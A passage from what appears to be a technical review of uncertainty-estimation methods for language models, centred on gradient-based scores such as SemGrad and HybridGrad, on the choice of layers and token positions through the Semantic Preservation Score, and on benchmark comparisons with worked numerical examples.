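On one GSM8K question, the bound was much larger when the model answered incorrectly. Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims, and he earns $60 from working on 12 trees. The model has to find the average number of branches he trimmed per tree. With the original prompt, it answered correctly (20) and the bound was 8.2. When the researchers added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, the model answered incorrectly and the bound rose to 47. When they also removed the worked examples and told the model to use algebra, it answered incorrectly and the bound was about 49,000.

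This is partly because they calculate the bound just before the final number, after the model has written out its working. By then the answer follows almost automatically from the working, just as "midfielder" follows from "left". A huge bound therefore shows only that the number follows firmly from the working, which may itself contain the mistake.

The bound may be more useful for choosing prompts. Liu, Wang and colleagues revised prompts to improve both accuracy and the bound, then tested them by paraphrasing the questions, swapping in synonyms and reordering the examples. On the harder MMLU group, accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, and worst-case accuracy under these changes rose from 15% to 30%. Because they also selected for accuracy, these gains can't be attributed entirely to the bound. In a separate comparison, prompts selected by the probability of the right answer reached 70% accuracy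 and 40% worst-case accuracy, while prompts selected with the help of the bound reached 72% and 65%.

### Whether the disturbance preserves meaning

None of the four methods checks its disturbances as carefully as Li and colleagues checked their paraphrases.

| Method | What it disturbs | Direction | Check on meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | All token embeddings | Random, or against the response | Whether text written from the disturbed embeddings is coherent |
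| Noise injection | Feed-forward activations | Random | None directly, but accuracy holds up |
| CCPS | Final hidden state | Against the chosen token | None |
| Token Constraint Bound | Final hidden state, by formula only | All directions | None |

Wen and colleagues come closest to testing whether the noise preserves meaning. They let the model continue from disturbed embeddings at several points in its responses, and the new text was coherent and stayed on the task. In the football puzzle, the model even repeated the same wrong position for Claire. This shows that the noise doesn't make the input unintelligible, but not that the meaning stays the same, since a model that had read "Pierre" instead of "Marie" would also write coherent text.

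Steady accuracy is indirect evidence that noise injection preserves a question's meaning, since accuracy should fall if the noise often changed the model's interpretation of the question. On CSQA with Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 72.5% with noise and 72.1% without. The GSM8K case study is weaker evidence because the model got about three quarters of those questions wrong anyway. The lack of a direct check is not a serious gap here, though, because sampling different models doesn't require a disturbance that corresponds to a paraphrase.

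CCPS pushes the hidden state towards the competing answers, which is nearly the opposite of paraphrasing. Its good results show that a disturbance can help to predict errors without preserving meaning, as the damaged questions did for Inv-Entropy. They are evidence that a wide margin over the alternatives goes with correct answers, but little evidence about whether a model that has understood a question gives the same answer to every wording of it.

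Like a gradient norm, the Token Constraint Bound counts directions in which no paraphrase would move the state. Liu, Wang and colleagues used real paraphrases, but only to compare prompts. They didn't test whether predictions with a small bound are the ones that change when someone rewords the question.

That test would be fairly easy to run for any of these scores. Researchers could also match the noise to the size and shape of the changes that real paraphrases cause in the vectors, though this is harder for token embeddings because they don't line up across paraphrases.

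## Experiments that use gradients instead of perturbations

For very small perturbations, the gradient from one backward pass can replace random sampling. Researchers still have to choose which vector to take the gradient with respect to and how to reduce its thousands of components to one score. Early scores, mostly for image classifiers, used gradients with respect to the model's parameters, while SemGrad uses gradients with respect to hidden states that represent the question.

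### Parameter gradients in image classifiers

*Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) treats a large training gradient as "re-learning-stress", a sign that the network would have to change a lot to fit an example. It uses gradient measures from every layer to separate correct classifications from incorrect ones, and familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

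Computing this gradient requires a label, which a new image doesn't have. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) used a "confounding label" that doesn't correspond to any single class. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) used a uniform distribution over all the classes. Its score, GradNorm, is larger for familiar images, unlike the other scores, because a confident output is far from uniform and so produces a larger gradient.

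ExGrad, which Igoe and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need a label. It computes the gradient for every class and averages the lengths, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

ExGrad = Σ p(y) × ‖∇ log p(y)‖

In the earlier example of type 2 diabetes, a model correctly gave metformin a probability of 0.6 and sulfonylureas 0.4, and the slopes were 0.4 and −0.6. ExGrad is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The highest possible value in this example is 0.5, for an even split, so a model with the right probabilities gets almost the worst score. A model that gave metformin 0.99 would score 0.02.

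Wang and Ji refined ExGrad into REGrad, which reduces the dominance of the most probable class, gives deeper layers more weight, and averages the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the image. They tested it on two tasks that are easy to confuse: detecting images unlike the training data, and ranking a classifier's predictions by how likely they are to be right. These are their results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. The ranking measure, rAULC, is higher when errors are concentrated among the least certain predictions.

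| Score | Detecting unfamiliar images (AUROC) | Ranking right and wrong predictions (rAULC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 53.4 | 0.863 |
| ExGrad | 80.0 | 0.841 |
| REGrad, full version | 88.1 | 0.858 |

The gradient scores were far better than entropy at detecting unfamiliar images but only about as good at ranking predictions. Averaged over four classifiers, the ranking results were 0.904 for REGrad, 0.902 for entropy and 0.897 for ExGrad. Confidence scores for language models have to rank predictions, so the gradient scores' success at detecting unfamiliar images is weak evidence that they will help.

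GradNorm's AUROC on the house-number test was 10.7. Wang and Ji seem to have treated a large GradNorm value as evidence of uncertainty, whereas Huang, Geng and Li meant the reverse. With the sign corrected, the AUROC would be 89.3, slightly above REGrad's.

### How SemGrad works

Mingda Li, Rundong Lv and colleagues present SemGrad in *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* as the first gradient-based score for free-form answers. It works as follows:

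1. The model writes one answer.
2. Take the hidden states at one chosen token of the prompt, from the deeper half of the layers but without the last layer, and join them into a single vector h.
3. At each position in the answer, calculate the entropy ω of the next-token distribution.
4. Multiply each answer token's log probability by its ω and add up the results.
5. Run one backward pass to find the slope of this sum with respect to every component of h.
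6. Average the absolute values of the slopes.

As a formula, with d components in h and T tokens in the answer y, this is

SemGrad = (1/d) × Σᵢ |∂/∂hᵢ Σₜ ωₜ log p(yₜ)|

A higher score means more uncertainty. Suppose that h has only three components and the model answers "in Poland":

| Token | Entropy | Slopes of log p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in | 0.05 | 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 |
| Poland | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.5 |
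| Weighted sum | | 0.26, 0.07, −0.39 |

The score is the average of 0.26, 0.07 and 0.39, which is 0.24. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 components per hidden state, h would include layers 17 to 31 and have 61,440 components.

The choice of token and layers follows from the Semantic Preservation Score (SPS), which compares the hidden states of paraphrases with those of unrelated questions. Another reason to leave out the last layer is that later answer tokens can't attend to its output at the chosen token. Attention in each layer uses what the layer below produced at earlier positions, and the last layer has no layer above it.

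SemGrad measures only the influence that passes through the chosen token, but the answer's tokens can also attend directly to the words of the question. If a model copies "Curie" directly from the question, its answer may depend heavily on that word without a large gradient at the chosen token.

As in ESI, the entropy weights reduce the influence of predictable tokens such as "in". The weights don't require a separate model to judge which words matter. SemGrad treats them as constants in the backward pass, so the gradient doesn't include changes in the entropy.

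They also make the score depend more on the answer's probability. In the earlier example of a model with two possible answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer from 0.5 to 0.99 reduced the slope 50-fold, although the output depended on the hidden state in the same way. The same change lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.056, so the weighted slope falls about 600-fold. A confident answer will therefore nearly always get a low SemGrad score, whether or not it depends on wording.

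The formula also adds up the tokens' slopes before taking absolute values. If a small change in h makes one token more likely and another less likely, the two effects partly cancel out. ESI avoids this by measuring the shift at each position separately. The formula doesn't divide by answer length, so longer answers may tend to get higher scores.

SemGrad averages absolute slopes, which differs slightly from the gradient norm in the theory, which squares them. Squaring estimates the effect of random noise, while taking absolute values estimates the worst case, in which every component moves by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the answer's weighted log probability. Wen and colleagues' adversarial score shifts token embeddings this way, so SemGrad is close to a version of that score for hidden states.

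The distinction made no difference in practice. With Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA, *SemGrad* reports an AUROC of 69.42 for both versions. This makes sense if the slopes follow a similar pattern from one answer to the next, because the two averages then rise and fall together.

### ParaGrad and HybridGrad

To compare hidden states with parameters fairly, Li, Lv and colleagues define ParaGrad, which uses the same entropy-weighted calculation but takes gradients with respect to the output matrix. This matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

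For a one-token answer, ParaGrad has a simple form. If the answer has probability p and the final hidden state is f, the absolute slopes add up to

2 × ω × (1 − p) × (sum of the absolute components of f)

This follows from the softmax. The slopes for the answer's row of the matrix are (1 − p) times f, and the slopes for each other token's row are minus that token's probability times f. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, which gives the factor of 2.

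Apart from the size of f, everything in this expression comes from the output distribution. If p is 0.9 and the rest of the probability is on one other token, ω is 0.33 and the factor before the last bracket is 0.065. If p is 0.5, both are 0.69. So ParaGrad largely measures output confidence, much like the classifier scores that Igoe and colleagues analyzed. With longer answers, the tokens' contributions can partly cancel, but ParaGrad still doesn't measure how the output would respond to a change in the question.

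HybridGrad combines the two scores:

HybridGrad = (1 − e^(−ω̄)) × SemGrad + e^(−ω̄) × ParaGrad

Here ω̄ is the average entropy over the answer's tokens. The idea is that low entropy suggests that the question has one valid answer, in which case parameter gradients should work well, while high entropy suggests that it has several.

| Average entropy | ParaGrad's share | SemGrad's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
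| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

These shares describe each score's influence only if the two scores are similar in size. If one is usually much larger, it can dominate the result even with a smaller weight.

High entropy is also an unreliable sign that a question has several answers. If a model divides its probability evenly among three hormones in the type 1 diabetes example, HybridGrad will rely mostly on SemGrad, even though the question has only one right answer. This may do little harm, since either method should give such a model a high uncertainty score.

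### The gain comes from TruthfulQA

Li, Lv and colleagues tested the scores with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo on three datasets. SciQ and TriviaQA consist mainly of questions with one right answer, and TruthfulQA was the dataset with several valid answers. BEM, a small model that judges whether an answer matches a reference answer, did the grading. Of the eleven existing methods in the comparison, the strongest was SAR. The table gives the AUROCs that *SemGrad* reports, averaged over the three models:

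| Dataset | SAR | ExGrad | ParaGrad | SemGrad | HybridGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | 74.86 | 74.33 | 75.02 | 74.50 | 75.35 |
| TriviaQA | 84.13 | 83.37 | 84.81 | 82.50 | 83.90 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.99 | 64.06 | 66.95 | 70.25 | 70.53 |
| Average | 75.33 | 73.92 | 75.59 | 75.75 | 76.59 |

SemGrad leads SAR by only 0.4 points overall, and all of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, where SemGrad is 3.3 points ahead. It trails SAR by 0.4 points on SciQ and 1.6 points on TriviaQA. HybridGrad leads SAR by 1.3 points overall, and more than 90% of that lead also comes from TruthfulQA.

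The difference on SciQ is too small to mean much. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so an AUROC near 70 has a standard error of just under 2 points per model if about half of the answers are right. Averaging over three models and comparing methods on the same answers both reduce the error. The 3.3-point lead on TruthfulQA is therefore probably real, though it was found on only one dataset.

Comparing SemGrad with ParaGrad helps check whether SemGrad measures anything beyond the model's confidence in its answer. ParaGrad does slightly better on SciQ and TriviaQA, so there is no sign that the slopes at the hidden states help on those datasets. SemGrad does better by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the slopes contain extra information there.

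SemGrad beats ExGrad by 6.2 points on TruthfulQA. ParaGrad, which uses parameter gradients as ExGrad does, beats ExGrad by 2.9 points, so nearly half of SemGrad's improvement comes from changes unrelated to hidden states, such as the entropy weights.

Removing those weights from SemGrad lowered its AUROC only from 69.42 to 68.98 on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1, but by 3.4 points on TriviaQA. This fits the comparison with ParaGrad. SemGrad's results on TriviaQA seem to depend heavily on the model's output entropy, while its results on TruthfulQA come mostly from the gradient.

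### Whether several valid answers explain the gain

The theory predicts this pattern, since several valid answers should raise parameter gradients and SAR's score but not SemGrad's. But TruthfulQA also differs from the other two datasets in that its questions are about common misconceptions, so the gain could come from the kind of error models make on such questions or from the style of the answers. The 539 questions in *Why Don't You Know?* would make a better test, because each has a version with one valid answer and a version with several. If the theory is right, SemGrad's advantage should appear in going from the first version to the second.

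Another gradient score shows a similar split between datasets, which casts some doubt on the explanation. Grünefeld and colleagues combined a parameter gradient with p(1 − p). On TruthfulQA, their score had an average AUROC of 0.63 over four models, compared with 0.55 for P(True), a method in which the model is asked how likely its own answer is to be true. On TriviaQA, P(True) was the best method, at 0.69.

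Adding a parameter gradient to p(1 − p) raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.63, a statistically significant gain, whereas under SemGrad's theory a parameter gradient should do worst on that dataset. It made no significant difference on TriviaQA. With Phi-4, one of the models, the gradient part alone reached 0.63 on TruthfulQA. Something about TruthfulQA other than its multiple answers may therefore favour gradients. The evidence is limited because the gain was small and the two Llama models did better with p(1 − p) than with the gradient.

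Grünefeld and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that on TriviaQA a model may be equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so its uncertainty predicts correctness poorly. SemGrad's results don't support this as a general rule, because every method in the table above has an AUROC over 82 on TriviaQA. The low scores in Grünefeld and colleagues' test probably have more to do with their models or set-up.

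ESI, which measures stability with real paraphrases, led SAR by a similar 3.7 points on TruthfulQA in its own tests, which used a partly different set of models. It also beat SAR by 1.4 points on SciQ and 1.9 on TriviaQA, two datasets where SemGrad fell behind.

This may be because tiny disturbances barely affect a guess, as Wen and colleagues' poor results on biographies suggest, whereas a paraphrase changes the words the guess may depend on. A gradient measures the effect of even smaller changes, so it should have the same weakness.

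### Speed and practical limits

SemGrad's clearest advantage is its speed. According to *SemGrad*, both SemGrad and HybridGrad take about a tenth as long per question as methods that sample several answers. They could probably be even faster. Because of a limitation in the PyTorch software library, the current code wastes time and memory computing gradients for the hidden states at every token, when it needs them for only one.

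The score is also deterministic once the model has written its answer, whereas a score based on five or ten samples varies with the samples drawn.

The main restriction is that SemGrad requires white-box access, which sampling methods and simple paraphrasing don't.

For each new model, the method also requires generating paraphrases for a small set of questions and using them to find the token with the highest SPS. This only has to be done once per model because the same token works across datasets, but the choice of token depends on the special markers in the model's chat format.

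The experiments cover only short answers. In a long answer, many tokens contain little information, and their gradients may obscure those of the few tokens that matter. A single score for the whole text also can't show which claim is doubtful. Wen and colleagues' adversarial score is more useful for finding doubtful claims because it gives each token its own value with a similar amount of computation.

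SemGrad uses paraphrases only to choose where to measure the gradient. Its AUROCs measure how well the score predicts correctness, so they don't show whether the answers with large gradients are the ones that change when someone rewords the question. The comparison with ESI on TriviaQA suggests that these may often be different answers.

### Gradients as features for a classifier

No independent group seems to have replicated SemGrad yet. Two other papers from 2026 look for patterns in the gradient, whereas SemGrad reduces it to its length. Their approach could preserve information that SemGrad discards, since two gradients of the same length can point in different directions.

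*Grad Detect* (2026) uses the direction of the gradient in each layer. It tests eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, PopQA and TruthfulQA. A language model labels each response as correct, incorrect or not an answer, and half of the labelled responses serve as references. The gradients of the three groups point in measurably different directions, and the method performs better than the confidence-based and sampling-based scores it was compared with.

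*GRADE* (2026) uses the way gradients occupy different subspaces (sets of directions) to predict whether a model has enough knowledge to answer a question. Its tests include factual questions and mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Unlike SemGrad, *Grad Detect* depends on graded answers. Like CCPS, it can therefore use any pattern that correlates with errors, including a question's topic, so its success doesn't show that gradients predict mistakes by measuring stability.

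## Experiments on which layer and token position hold the meaning

SemGrad takes its gradient at one token position and a range of layers, so its score depends on how well those hidden states represent the question. One way to choose the states is to find ones that are similar across paraphrases of a question but different for other questions. Another is to find the layer from which a simple classifier best predicts the model's uncertainty or errors. Both methods tend to select layers in the second half of the network, but a state can meet either criterion without being a good place to measure stability.

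### How SPS compares hidden states

The Semantic Preservation Score (SPS) starts from a small set of questions and several paraphrases of each, which GPT writes. The model under study processes all of them. For layer l and token position t,

SPS(l, t) = S_within(l, t) − S_across(l, t)

S_within and S_across are the average similarities between the hidden states of paraphrases of one question and of different questions, respectively. Because paraphrases differ in length, token positions line up best in the chat template (the fixed markers around each message) and when counted from the end of the prompt.

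Take two questions in two wordings each, and let the hidden states have only three components:

| Wording | State at layer X | State at layer Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In which country was Marie Curie born? | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 20) |
| Marie Curie was a native of which country? | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 20) |
| Who wrote *Dracula*? | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 20) |
| Which author wrote *Dracula*? | (−3, 4, 0) | (−3, 4, 20) |

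A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. At layer X every vector has length 5. The dot product of the two Curie states is 20, so their similarity is 20/25 = 0.8, and the two *Dracula* states also have a similarity of 0.8. The four pairs that mix the questions have similarities of 0, −0.6, 0.6 and 0, which average 0. At layer Y the calculation is the same except for the large third component:

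| | Layer X | Layer Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S_within | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| S_across | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| SPS | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Comparing paraphrases alone would favor layer Y, mainly because its states share a component unrelated to either question. The extreme case is a token before the question, such as one in a fixed system message. It can't attend to the question, so its hidden state is the same for every question. S_within and S_across are then both exactly 1, which makes the SPS zero.

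Real hidden states contain shared components of this kind. *DMDIntel* (2026), which presents a method for interpreting language models, reports one that affected its choice of layer for representing an input sentence. From the middle of the network onwards, the sentence's vectors became increasingly similar to a vector that represents the instruction in the prompt. The method therefore uses a layer where this similarity is still below 0.25.

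However, the subtraction in SPS can lower a layer's score too much. Layers X and Y differ only by a constant, so they contain the same information about the questions, and a later layer could easily remove the constant. Subtracting the average state of all four wordings before comparing them would give both layers the same score. Without that step, a low SPS may mean that a state has lost the question's meaning or only that the states share a large component.

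### One token and a band of layers

*SemGrad* found that each model has one best token position, which stays the same across datasets. In Llama 3.1 it is the template marker that opens the header naming the next speaker. In Qwen3 it is the marker that opens a new message, and in Mistral-Nemo it is the last token of the user's message. Both template markers appear several times in a prompt, but only an occurrence after the question can contain information about it, so the best position in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 is presumably the marker at the start of the model's own turn.

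The hidden state at a template marker can hold the meaning of a question. The marker's token embedding is the same in every prompt, so any difference in this state between questions must come from attention to earlier tokens. The token after the marker is also nearly always the same, so the model needs little of the state to predict it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) suggests that at other token positions, hidden states near the final layer mainly serve to predict the next token.

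Most of the high scores came from the deeper half of the layers. The lower layers mainly reflect which words appear in the question, so they place two differently worded paraphrases further apart. Within the deeper half, a range of neighboring layers scored high rather than just one, which is why SemGrad joins the hidden states of many layers.

### Differences among good states are small

Hidden states with a high SPS also gave SemGrad a higher AUROC. This wasn't guaranteed, because SPS doesn't use graded answers and could have favored a state that is useless for predicting errors. States with a low SPS, from early layers or badly matched token positions, barely captured uncertainty.

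Among the good states, the choice mattered much less. These are results for Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA:

| Hidden states used for the gradient | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Best token, all layers in the band | 69.42 |
| Last input token instead of the best token | 69.07 |
| Best token, top layer of the band only | 68.13 |
| States with a low SPS | Much lower |

Using the last input token instead of the best token lost only 0.35 points, which could easily be chance. Using a single layer lost 1.29 points, which is more likely to be a real difference but still a modest one. SPS therefore seems more useful for ruling out bad states than for ranking good ones.

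The low AUROC of the low-SPS states also has more than one possible explanation. An early token's state may not contain the whole question, or the answer may depend very little on that token. In the second case, its gradient would be uninformative even if the state represented the meaning well. Comparing states with equal influence on the answer would separate these explanations.

### Choosing the layer that best predicts uncertainty

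*Semantic Entropy Probes* introduced a different way to choose a layer. It used probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to predict whether a model's sampled answers would have high or low semantic entropy. The probes worked consistently on mid-to-late layers, and they also worked at the last input token, before the model had written any of its answer.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, use this result to choose the input for a small network that predicts how a model's answers will be distributed. They train a probe for semantic entropy on every layer at the prompt's last token, and keep the layer with the highest accuracy on validation questions. They also report the best layer for a probe that predicts whether the answer will be correct. On TriviaQA the two probes chose these layers:

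| Model | Number of layers | Best for semantic entropy | Best for correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 24 | 32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 19 | 15 |
| Ministral 8B | 36 | 34 | 33 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19 | 22 |

Every selected layer is at or beyond the midpoint of the network, which agrees with the SPS scan. But the selections range from the midpoint to 94% of the way through, and in Qwen3 8B the layers selected for the two targets are eight apart. If many layers in a band are about equally good, small differences in the validation data may determine which one is selected.

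Phillips and colleagues also tested whether several layers are better than one. Joining the three deepest layers raised the average AUROC from 0.712 to 0.727 with Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.721 to 0.739 with Ministral 8B, but lowered it from 0.660 to 0.628 with Qwen3 4B. They attribute the drop to overfitting, because their network had only 4,000 training questions and joining layers triples the size of its input. SemGrad has no trained part that could overfit, so this result isn't evidence against its use of a band of layers.

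The amount of information in a single hidden state varies a lot by model. For each question, Phillips and colleagues compared their network's predicted spread with the actual spread of 32 sampled answers. The average rank correlation was 0.60 with Ministral 8B, 0.42 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 with Qwen3 4B. Making the network larger hardly changed its AUROC, so they conclude that the information available in the hidden state limits performance. A selection rule that finds a good state in one model can therefore find a poor one in another.

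### Predicting errors is not the same as holding the meaning

A hidden state can predict errors without representing what a question means. If it recorded only how obscure the person in the question is, it might predict errors quite well. But it would place questions about equally obscure people close together, so its SPS would be low.

The information needed to predict correctness seems to occupy only a few directions in the hidden state. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a question followed by a right or wrong answer and trained probes on the hidden state at the last token. On TruthfulQA, the best probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. When they reduced the hidden states to a few directions chosen to predict correctness, the AUROC peaked at two to eight directions and then fell. A hidden state has thousands of components, so the same layer could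 hold both this information and the question's meaning, but good results in predicting correctness don't establish that the layer represents meaning well, or the reverse.

The best layer for correctness was between 46% and 75% of the way through the model in the eight newer models, and was the last layer in the three GPT-2 models. Cho and colleagues say that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, but this depends on the contrast with GPT-2, as there is no clear trend among the newer models. The best layer was at 56%, 46% and 53% in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and at 61%, 75% and 69% in Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion.

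They also ran a check resembling SPS, in which they wrote five paraphrases of each answer and compared the variance between answers with the variance among paraphrases of one answer. The ratio, an F statistic, was 17.4, and a probe reached an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrases it hadn't seen. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't simply recognise the wording of an answer.

An F statistic grows with the number of paraphrases, so 17.4 overstates the separation. If this is the standard F statistic, the underlying variance between answers is about (17.4 − 1)/5 = 3.3 times the variance among paraphrases. The check also used paraphrased answers, whereas SemGrad requires a state that groups paraphrased questions.

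SPS is more practical than selection by predictiveness because it needs neither graded answers nor repeated sampling, and its choice of token held across datasets. Cho and colleagues' probes depend much more on the dataset. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, they had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five newer models in that test.

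### Do other studies agree on the deeper half?

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) is the closest independent check on the SPS scan. It measured the similarity of English paraphrases at each layer, representing each sentence by its last three tokens, joined or averaged. Randomly paired sentences had a similarity of zero at every layer, so a component shared by all sentences can't explain the similarity of the paraphrases. That similarity fell clearly only at the last layer, which supports SemGrad's decision to exclude that layer.

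The same study also took each sentence's vector and removed a direction that represents the sentence's meaning. This made the vectors of paraphrases much less similar, especially in the central layers. SemGrad's rule uses only the deeper half of the layers, so it may discard some layers just before the midpoint that represent meaning well.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, measured how far a hidden state moves when a sentence's meaning changes, relative to how far it moves under paraphrase. This ratio generally rose with depth, and separation was clearest in mid-to-late layers. Their data cover nine models, but the published layer profile shows only one example, from Llama. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) also found that texts from different domains become easier to separate in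 deeper layers.

Studies with other goals mostly point to layers between the middle and the end of the model. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison across 32 embedding tasks in which intermediate layers often beat the final one. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies that compare hidden states with recorded brain activity, where OPT models matched the brain activity best about three quarters of the way through. It also reports that in multilingual models, the similarity between languages grew until about the same depth and then declined. That result is directly relevant here because translation preserves meaning much as paraphrase does.

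Across these results, the earliest layers and the last one are poor choices, but the evidence doesn't support an exact boundary at the midpoint. *Where meaning lives* (2026) studied features of word meaning such as emotion and concreteness, and found that both the extraction method and the model's architecture changed which layers looked best. It warns that conclusions based on a single method may be unstable.

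### Dependence on paraphrases, questions and templates

Flaws in the paraphrases affect the results of an SPS scan. Some models write paraphrases that are closer to the original than others do. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the average similarity between the sentence embeddings of questions and their paraphrases typically ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 on two datasets. For paraphrases by Qwen3 8B, it was always above 0.81.

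Near-copies raise S_within at every layer, but probably most at the early layers. "Who wrote *Dracula*?" and "Who was it that wrote *Dracula*?" share all their important words, so a layer that represented only words would place them close together. Paraphrases with different vocabulary are a better test of whether a layer represents meaning.

The choice of questions with different meanings matters just as much. If the set mixes questions about Marie Curie with questions about *Dracula*, a state that represents only the topic will have a high SPS, even though a model also has to distinguish Curie's country of birth from her year of birth to answer correctly.

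Dasgupta and colleagues' dataset would allow a harder test. It has 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases, ten sentences on the same topic with a different meaning, and ten on a different topic. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase asks which language holds official status there, a same-topic question asks for France's national currency, and a different-topic question asks for the longest river in South America. Computing S_across from same-topic questions like the one about currency would show whether SemGrad's chosen token separates meanings or only topics.

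The text around a question can also change what a hidden state represents. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* describes PromptEOL, a method that places a sentence in a template asking for its meaning in one word. The hidden state at the end of that prompt works as a sentence embedding without further training. A new system message or an instruction to answer briefly might likewise change which token has the highest SPS. If a base model has no chat template, the last input token is the obvious substitute, and the small loss with Llama 3.1 suggests it would work, at least in similar models.

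### Whether the gradient follows paraphrases

SPS describes where the hidden states of paraphrases lie, whereas SemGrad needs to know how the answer's probability changes between them. At layer X in the earlier example, rewording the Curie question moves the hidden state by (−1, 3, 0). Suppose two models both have these states but use them differently. To a first approximation, the change in log p is the dot product of the gradient and this movement:

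| Gradient of log p | Average absolute slope | Change in log p after rewording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1, 0) | 1.33 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0.3, 0) | 0.13 | 1.0 |

Rewording has no effect on the first model's answer, but multiplies the probability of the second model's answer by about 2.7. The second model would nevertheless score as ten times more stable on a measure based on the average slope. The SPS is 0.80 for both models, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

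A perfect S_within would make this worse, because no paraphrase would move the hidden state. The gradient might still predict errors, perhaps by reflecting how close the question is to others with different answers, but it wouldn't measure stability under paraphrase.

Dasgupta and colleagues provide a way to separate the directions. For each original sentence, they record how the last token's hidden state moves under ten paraphrases and under ten changes of meaning. They then look for directions v in which the ratio

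variance under changes of meaning / variance under paraphrase

is as large as possible. The part of the hidden state along these directions should represent meaning, and the rest should mostly represent wording.

To test this, they replaced the meaning part of one sentence's hidden state with that of another and let the model finish its computation. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the original and new next-token distributions, using paraphrases and changes of meaning that they had held back when finding the directions:

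| Source of the new meaning part | Llama 3 8B | Range over nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A paraphrase | 0.040 | 0.034–0.052 |
| A sentence from the same group with a different meaning | 0.360 | 0.337–0.427 |
| A sentence from another group | 0.986 | 0.974–0.986 |

In Llama, a change of meaning within the group had about nine times the effect of a paraphrase. Part of this contrast follows from the method, which selects directions in which paraphrases differ little, so swapping in a paraphrase's meaning part barely changes the hidden state. Another problem is that the layer profile uses 32 directions, but ten changes of meaning can define at most ten.

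Swapping the rest of the hidden state is a more revealing test, because paraphrases differ there. If the rest represented only wording, and wording didn't affect the model's output, the swap should hardly change the output. In the model for which Dasgupta and colleagues show results, the output changed noticeably, and about as much for paraphrases as for changes of meaning. They conclude that the rest still contains some of the meaning. Another possible explanation is that the model's output depends on wording. Some of that dependence would be harmless, since their paraphrases include questions turned into statements, which are naturally followed by different words.

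SemGrad could use a similar separation to count only the slopes in directions that real paraphrases take. This would be closer to the original idea of stability than averaging over every component of the hidden states. But Dasgupta and colleagues find a separate set of directions for each original sentence and don't claim that one set works for all. If the directions differ from question to question, SemGrad would need new paraphrases for each question and lose much of its speed advantage.

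## Experiments on the space in which answers are compared

Methods that collect fresh answers require a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Researchers mostly use an entailment model, a general sentence embedding or the answering model's own hidden states, but they can also ask a language model. Each option produces errors, some large enough to reverse a confidence score.

### How a comparison can go wrong

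Suppose a user asks each of two models four times when the Titanic sank. Model D is consistent, answering "The Titanic sank in 1912." twice and "1912." twice. Model E contradicts itself, answering "The Titanic sank in 1912." twice and "The Titanic sank in 1921." twice.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured how similar a general sentence encoder rates contradictory and equivalent answers. They had a language model change the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers while keeping the rest of the sentence. The average cosine similarity between the original and the altered answer was 0.91. They also paired correct full-sentence answers with the bare reference answer, such as "Paris", and the average was only 0.36. The encoder therefore placed contradictory answers much closer together on average than equivalent ones,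 so no similarity cutoff can group the equivalent answers while separating the contradictory ones.

To see the effect on a confidence score, take the one that Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) introduced in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*:

uncertainty = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

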